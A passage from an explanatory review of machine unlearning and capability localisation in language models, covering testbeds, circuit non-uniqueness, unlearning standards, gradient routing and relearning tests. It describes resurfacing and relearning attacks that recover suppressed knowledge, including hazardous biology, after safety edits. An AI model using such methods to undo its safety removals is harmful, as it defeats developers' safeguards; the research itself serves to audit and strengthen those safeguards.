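The researchers divided the invented people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The eligible weights excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers. They then continued training the model on ordinary text mixed with text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, while text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Afterwards, they trained the last two layers to answer questions about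 personal details, using 150 of the people.

The data to forget came from three groups, and the data to keep came from another three. For each type of detail, the test covers 100 people from the data to forget and 100 from the data to keep, all of whose details the model had memorised. A perfectly targeted unlearning method would change only the weights that belong to the groups to be forgotten, which make up 15% of the eligible weights.

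To measure this, the researchers gave every weight a score $s$, for example the size of its change during unlearning. They then compared the weights inside the correct sets with those outside:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_{\text{in}}>s_{\text{out}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{in}}=s_{\text{out}})$$

A value of 1 means every weight inside outranks every weight outside, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The reported value uses whichever of the several scoring methods tried favoured the method most.

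They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit rewrites MLP weights in a few early and middle layers, which its developers chose using causal tracing. MemFlex finds the parts of the network where the gradients for the data to forget and the data to keep point in different directions. SimNPO has no localisation step and trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. For comparison, the researchers added OracleGrad, which is given the correct weights and can change only those.

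| Method | Precision, 1B model | Precision, 7B model | Email tokens still correct, 1B model | Email addresses after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | many returned |
| MemFlex | 0.500–0.501 | 0.500 | 36.8% | many returned |
| SimNPO | 0.515–0.516 | 0.512–0.516 | 17.7% | some returned |
| OracleGrad | 0.913–0.915 | 0.910–0.911 | 1.6% | fewest returned |

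The precision ranges cover all four types of detail, and the oracle's 0.915 is for email addresses in the smaller model. SimNPO made the model much worse at reproducing the email addresses, even though its changes were barely concentrated in the weights that stored them. An auditor therefore can't infer from successful forgetting that a method located the right weights.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit only some parts of the network, but the planted sets of weights are spread throughout it. Most weights inside and outside the sets therefore do not change, and these ties push the score towards 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within only the parts that these methods could edit, and it was no better.

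The oracle's high score follows largely from its design. If we score weights by how much they changed, and the oracle changed no weights outside the sets, a score of 0.915 would mean that about 83% of the weights inside the sets changed measurably.

The last column comes from a resurfacing attack. The researchers repeated the question-answering training with details of other people, then asked each model about the 100 forgotten people. A person's detail counted as leaked if the model revealed it at least once in 200 attempts. The oracle's model leaked the fewest email addresses. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases facts rather than hiding them.

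That link is plausible but not firmly established. The oracle differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as in the weights it may change. A fairer comparison would apply the oracle's objective to all weights, or to an equally large random set. SimNPO, despite its poor precision, matched the oracle's resistance to the attack for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. But some of SimNPO's resistance may come from general damage to the model. In the 7B model, it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5 points.

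The testbed has other limits as an answer key for capabilities. A model can memorise each email address separately, but subtraction has to work on pairs of numbers the model has never seen. The locations are also artificial. In a preliminary comparison, the models memorised about as much when each group had whole units and attention heads instead of scattered weights. They memorised too little to be useful when the sets held only 1% or 2% of the weights. A model can apparently store facts in almost any large enough set of weights, so the experiment reveals little about where ordinary training would put them. If ordinary storage is more orderly than a random scatter, a localisation method could fail on LACUNA and still work on other models.

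The planted location is also coarse, since each group's set in the 7B model contains roughly 300 million weights for 200 people. The set contains the weights that could change while the model learned a fact, but the model may also use other weights to recall it. Attention heads with no weights in the set could be just as necessary for recall.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A localisation method might also find only one of several correct answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Of its possible circuits, 85 reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in 536 consistent ways.

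Starting from an algorithm did not settle where the capability was located. The researchers wrote two different algorithms for the function and looked for groups of units that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of either algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions. A language model must fit many tasks into its weights, which may rule out some alternative explanations, but it also has far more possible circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one task if the contributions of a model's connections are roughly additive.

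Thirty connections, for example, have about 1.07 billion possible subsets. If each subset's total contribution lies between 0 and 100, and differences below 0.01 don't affect the answer, there are about 10,000 distinguishable totals. On average, more than 100,000 subsets would share each total.

Experiments on language models confirm that circuits vary, but the results support different interpretations of that variation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a copying task in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They varied only how common the input tokens were in the training data, and got different circuits for common and rare tokens. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band also helped with the other bands. In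 all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on similar inputs also gave different circuits.

The tests could detect real differences. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of the networks used different parts for the two rules. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in both what they did and which connections they contained.

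Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale examined whether two competent auditors would write the same statement about a model, of the kind they might have to file under the EU's AI Act. The study covered one task in GPT-2 small, which was to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, using only options from published software, and translated each resulting circuit into a statement about its size and the layers it mainly used.

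Among the 7,561 analyses that returned a circuit, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. About 48% of the analyses placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers in which they placed the behaviour, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

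Mahale proposes that an auditor should list the defensible settings, run them all, and file a statement only if enough of them agree. In the study, the most common statement reached 41% agreement, below even the most lenient threshold of 80%.

To test whether the circuits did the same thing despite their differences, Mahale checked whether they got the same examples right. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

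$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, so agreement was barely above chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable. But about a third of the analyses returned circuits with only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the weakest circuits averaged 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing between two names. When two circuits barely do the task, their disagreement may not show that there are two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues' evidence seems better here because they tested whether a shared core could perform the task. Mahale's study is more relevant to an auditor who has to choose settings without knowing which ones give a good circuit. It covers one model and one task, so the percentages may not apply to other models or tasks.

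Other evidence suggests that circuits are unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping examples for others with the same meaning can change a circuit substantially. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports little overlap between circuits for different wordings of a task, even in a model where only 3.7 million of 110 million weights are nonzero.

Small groups of units can also have substitutes. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three small language models questions such as "What is the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activity with their activity from a question about the country itself. This made the models prefer "France" to "Paris", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that between one and eight units were enough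 to change the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no units each changed it. Some of the effect came from disruption rather than information about the country, since activity from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer.

However, alternative circuits don't always work without the original. *Query Circuits* (2025) removed the circuits it had found for individual questions and tested everything that remained. The remainder did about as badly as a random circuit, though it should have contained any completely separate circuit that was sufficient. The alternatives may therefore share a few indispensable connections, even if they differ in most others.

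### What each definition can honestly claim

Non-uniqueness is the biggest problem for the weight-based definition, because a developer who deletes one sufficient set of weights may leave another in place, as in Csordás and colleagues' addition networks. An auditor can reduce this risk by repeating the search with different examples, settings and starting values. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that most searches select. A claim of necessity also requires removing everything that any search selected, then testing both subtraction and related tasks. An honest claim would then be: "These weights are sufficient for the subtractions we tested, and most of them recurred in 15 of 20 searches. Removing all the sets we found stopped subtraction but also reduced accuracy on addition by 40 points."

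A developer who confined training as LACUNA does could also claim that certain material changed only certain weights. That claim describes how the model learned, and the auditor would still need ablations to find out what the model now uses.

The feature-based definition can still be used when a capability has several locations, provided that the auditor doesn't claim to have found the only one. Baeumel and colleagues' digit swaps in Llama 3 8B, for example, would let an auditor report that the activity of the ones-digit units often controls the last digit of a sum. That finding could help someone monitor or steer the model, but it doesn't show that the model would be unable to add without those units.

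Under the population definition, alternative sets of units are expected, because many different subsets of the votes can be enough for the right answer. The uncertainty is in the membership rule, because different ways of ranking units give populations of very different sizes. An honest claim therefore includes the rule, for example: "The units that meet this rule account for 90% of the model's success at subtraction within these layers, while equally large random populations of influential units account for 30%." Of the three kinds of claim, this one best fits the current evidence on subtraction in Llama3-8B, although no one has yet run the comparison with random influential units. It gives little help to a developer who wants to delete subtraction, because most of the same units also seem to be used for addition.

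## Which definition can support the claim that a capability has been removed?

If a developer deletes part of a model and the model stops subtracting, the auditor still has to choose what to compare the edited model with. That choice largely determines whether the auditor can claim that the ability to subtract has been removed.

### Strict and weak standards

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers apply the word "unlearning" to too many different goals. They would reserve it for one strict standard. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the part to forget, the edited model should be indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Training involves random choices, so the comparison is between the results of many possible runs:

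$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big)\le\tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the edited model, $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ is the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of outcomes, and $\tau$ is the largest distance the auditor will accept. The auditor can measure this distance in weights or in behaviour. An exact match is rarely possible for a large model.

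Weaker standards are based only on the model's outputs. The most common requires that the model no longer answer a set of test questions correctly. A developer can meet it by training the model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling activations, teaching a false answer or filtering what users see. Yoon and colleagues think these can be good safeguards, but none shows that the data no longer influences the model.

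A lower score isn't always better. Suppose a model trained without subtraction problems still gets 20% of them right, because it has learned something useful from addition and counting backwards. To match this reference, an edited model would also have to score 20%, so a score of 0% is too low.

The strict standard also requires removing abilities the model derived from the data. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trained a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission. To meet the standard, the model must stop reproducing the solutions and also lose any improvement on new problems that a model retrained without them would lack.

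Where possible, an auditor should judge an edit's selectivity by comparing its damage to other tasks against the retrained model, not the original. Long division involves repeated subtraction, so a model that never learned to subtract might be unable to do it. An edit that stopped subtraction but left long division intact would look very selective compared with the original model, but comparison with the retrained model would suggest that the edited model can still subtract internally.

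The standard is better suited to claims about removing data than to claims about removing capabilities. A developer could delete every subtraction exercise from the training data, and the model might still learn to subtract from receipts and bank statements. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model may know things it could have learned from the remaining data. To claim that a capability is gone, the auditor also has to check that the reference model lacks it. When retraining a very large model is too expensive, as it usually is, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute, such as a smaller retraining study, and stating what it stands in for.

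### Equal outputs, different models

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model can match the reference model's outputs and still have the capability. In one experiment, the model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. They trained one model on all four operations and English text. For the reference model, they replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text.

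They then trained the first model to copy the reference model's outputs on both kinds of problem, until the two models' outputs nearly matched. As a control, they trained a network with random weights to copy the same outputs.

All three models behaved almost identically. But in 500 steps of training on multiplication and division, the first model relearned much faster than the control and the reference, which relearned at about the same rate. The same happened with 100-million-parameter models that had to keep English and lose Korean. A distance that compares only current behaviour can therefore be close to zero even when the capability is merely suppressed. Yoon and colleagues also recommend testing recovery and comparing it with the retrained model.

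The control suggests a way to remove a capability without finding a module. Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed the capability with existing unlearning methods, then trained a fresh network to copy the suppressed model. The copy relearned the capability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A version that needs less compute starts from a partly randomised copy of the suppressed model. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the compute. But the result depends on the quality of the suppressed model. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left accuracy at 80% on the operations to keep and 1.3% on those to remove, while another left 62% and 6.8%.

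A relearning test also needs careful design because its result can depend on the skill, as *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found with an artificial grammar. After moderate fine-tuning on data without certain rules, a network relearned most of those rules much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. This advantage disappeared after longer fine-tuning. The exception was the lowest-level rules, which a random network learned in very few steps. The fine-tuned network took longer to relearn them because training first had to undo their suppression. For a very simple skill, relearning more slowly than from scratch is therefore weak evidence of removal.

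The training text must not contain the answers to the test questions, or the auditor may be measuring new learning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a test that follows this rule, so that any recovery points to information the model still held. For subtraction, the auditor could train on one set of number pairs and test on another. One such test isn't enough, because forgotten material can stay hidden through long training on one set of texts and return quickly after training on another, as it did in an experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026).

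### Making a module in order to delete it

Except for the clustered modules and LACUNA's planted facts, all the language-model modules discussed so far were found after training. A developer can instead decide before training which weights will hold a capability, in order to delete those weights later.

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. The gradient for a weight indicates how a small change to it would affect the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which examples adjust which weights by blocking or rescaling gradients. They use this to remove capabilities from language models in three steps:

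1. Expand: add new units to chosen layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On selected words in the unwanted texts, slow or even reverse learning in the original part of those layers, so that the new units learn most of what these words teach. All units still take part in the predictions.
3. Ablate: delete the new units, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested this method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to make it forget the stories that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, the method worked better than filtering out the labelled ones. They attribute this to absorption. Once the new units have learned something useful from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones, which leaves less error for the other units to learn from.

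With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to relearning. Once the researchers corrected for gradient routing's general damage to the model, the method did no better than RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a finished model to move its activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. Performance on the stories to keep also fell as gradient routing was applied to more data.

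In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, deleting the region intended for virology raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. The region had evidently contributed a lot to predicting text unrelated to virology. The effect became selective only after a short repair on general text. After the repair and a brief relearning test, the loss remained 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text.

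*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced selective gradient masking, which deals with this by training the model to work without the region. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, aiming to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each of the 16 layers, they designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. These dimensions imply that the designated part has about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model.

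Training treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Designated weights during prediction | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | on | designated weights only |
| Labelled as another topic | off | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | on | both |

For a biology article, the model predicts the text with all its weights and calculates all the gradients as usual. The method then sets the gradients outside the designated part to zero before the update. After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero.

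The training step in the second row of the table makes this deletion less harmful. If the designated weights were always on, the rest of the model could come to rely on them for history or geography as well. Shilov and colleagues therefore labelled a random 10% of the non-biology articles as safe and trained on them with the designated weights switched off. The remaining 90% were unlabelled, and some, such as articles on medicine, presumably contained some biology.

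Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks from unlabelled text into the other weights. They trained a smaller model on English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is very small.

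### How fast biology came back

Shilov and colleagues then trained all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps each model needed to match the prediction loss on biology of an ordinary model trained on everything. The weak filter had removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter had also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

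| Model | Steps to regain the baseline | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model treated with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had therefore left most of the knowledge easy to recover. The masked model needed about as much biology text as models trained on little biology. The dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so 92 million is two-thirds of the total.

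If the forget set is the articles labelled as biology, the weakly filtered model is the retrained reference that Yoon and colleagues ask for. The masked model took 25 more steps than this reference to relearn biology, but that may reflect general damage rather than better removal. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about as good as the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long as the weakly filtered one, but it relearned faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed some of the knowledge rather than removing it.

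The paper expresses each penalty as the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would be unnecessary to reach the same loss. On general knowledge, the masked model's penalty was 5 or 6% (the paper gives both figures). On medicine, chemistry and the environment it was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. By the strict standard, we should expect a model that never read the biology articles to have a penalty of about 7% in these related fields. The other 31 points are a side effect of the method. The share due to missing biology could be somewhat larger, because the weak filter let some biology through.

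The word "removed" is also less apt because the masked model was already poor at biology before deletion, with a penalty of 85%, which deletion raised to 99%. Much of the biology that an ordinary model would have learned was therefore never in the module. A version with looser masking learned biology better, with a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after. Its module came closer to holding a working capability, but the deletion was less complete.

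Shilov and colleagues measured prediction loss rather than the ability to carry out dangerous tasks, and they describe their models as too small to test for that ability. They also expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt, as a user could with a model trained on filtered data.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. An 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module switched off, the model resisted relearning about as well as one trained on filtered data, and better than one that had undergone unlearning after training.

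Their results on a small model trained on children's stories show why the reference matters. With the relevant module off, the model was as good at one excluded topic as an ordinary model after 61% of its training. This doesn't mean that removal failed, since a model trained on filtered data reached 65%, presumably because the other stories contain most of the same language.

Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens from each excluded field, compared with 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment. Roland and colleagues present this as a test against an adversary with limited resources, and expect even filtered models to partly recover the capability with much more data or compute. An audit should therefore state how much further training the developer claims the removal can withstand.

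*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with gradient routing on larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The removable part is an adapter learned during fine-tuning, so the results concern behaviours acquired at that stage rather than knowledge from the original training.

### Why removal after training often reverses

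Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Across many texts, a layer's activations vary a great deal along a few directions (the dominant components) and only a little along the many others (the minor components). In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning methods mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning then reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, while changes to the minor components were more likely to last.

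A simplified theory predicts the same pattern. After $T$ steps of relearning, the share of the change that has been reversed along component $k$ is roughly

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component and $c$ is a constant. If 95% of the change has returned along one component, only about 3% has returned along another with a hundredth of the variance. Many texts share the dominant components, so training on some of the forgotten material also restores the activations for the rest. The theory treats training as approximately linear, which is a considerable simplification.

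To test the explanation, the researchers designed a method that steers unlearning away from the dominant components. One task was to make Llama-3.1-8B forget the dates of twentieth-century events, which it originally got right 68.4% of the time. They trained the model on some events and tested it on others. Two existing methods are MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions, and CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients.

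| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| With the new method | 29.0% | 49.5% |
| With CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| With both | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The new method made little difference by itself but helped when combined with CIR. Both methods avoid the dominant components, so the combined result still supports the explanation. In a test with computer-security questions, steering away from the dominant components protected better against relearning than steering away from the same number of random directions. In the experiment with dates, the combination slightly reduced accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, from 65.1% to 63.8%.

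The results don't establish removal by the strict standard. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the edited model with one that had never seen the dates. Their formula also predicts that changes to minor components reverse slowly rather than never, although they argue separately that relearning can't reliably reconstruct these components even with unlimited steps. A more cautious reading is that some suppression is much harder to undo than the rest.

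### What deletion shows under each definition

Blocking a feature supports only a claim of suppression, because the rest of the mechanism stays in place and further training can bypass the block, even one built into the weights. RMU changes weights to disrupt activations, and in the Wikipedia experiment most of its effect disappeared within 50 steps. A developer could use a relearning test to show that a particular feature-level edit lasts longer, but the evidence for the claim of removal would then come from that test.

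Removing a population of heuristics requires a measurement of what is left. Suppose the intact model gets 96% of subtractions right, and the model without the population gets 12% right. If a reference model that never learned subtraction gets 2% right, the remainder is

$$R=\frac{12-2}{96-2}\approx 0.11$$

so about 11% of the learned ability still shows in the answers. More may remain below the surface. In the voting model with twelve heuristics, deleting six makes the answer wrong, yet two new votes would make it right again. The auditor should therefore also measure how strongly the remaining units support the right answers, and then test how quickly the model relearns.

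Damage to other tasks needs the same comparison. If addition falls from 97% to 50% in the edited model while the reference still gets 95% right, 45 of the 47 lost points come from the deletion rather than from the absence of subtraction. In Llama3-8B, subtraction shares units with addition. Leaving those units in place protects addition but probably makes subtraction easier to rebuild with further training. Nikankin and colleagues tested the model with the units turned off but did not retrain it afterwards.

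The weight-based definition gives the developer something to delete permanently, which makes it the best starting point for a removal claim. But deletion only establishes that those weights are gone. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights, so deleting one set can leave the other intact. Cloud and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lo and others in which models relearned a concept very quickly after researchers pruned the units that represented it.

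A module made during training gives better support for a claim of removal, because the developer knows which texts could update which weights. In the Wikipedia experiment, no article labelled as biology changed the weights that remained after deletion, so any biology in those weights had to come from other articles. This only helps for weights that the method controls, though. In the bilingual experiment, both languages updated the table that converts tokens into numbers, so deleting the designated weights left behind whatever that table had learned about Spanish words.

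Labelling data this way would be hard for subtraction. Exercises are easy to recognise, but prices, dates and sports results can teach subtraction too, and nobody could mark every example. Absorption might draw much of what the model learns from unmarked examples into the designated weights, as it did with unlabelled Spanish, but a developer would have to measure the leakage for subtraction itself.

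Without such a record, even repeated searches of a finished model may miss a copy. A relearning test gives indirect evidence about undiscovered copies, because a model with a usable copy would probably relearn subtraction faster than a model that had never learned it would learn it. If the edited model learns as slowly as this reference model on several different sets of training problems, and the two models' other abilities are about equal, a useful hidden copy is unlikely. The test cannot rule out a copy that none of those problems reactivated.
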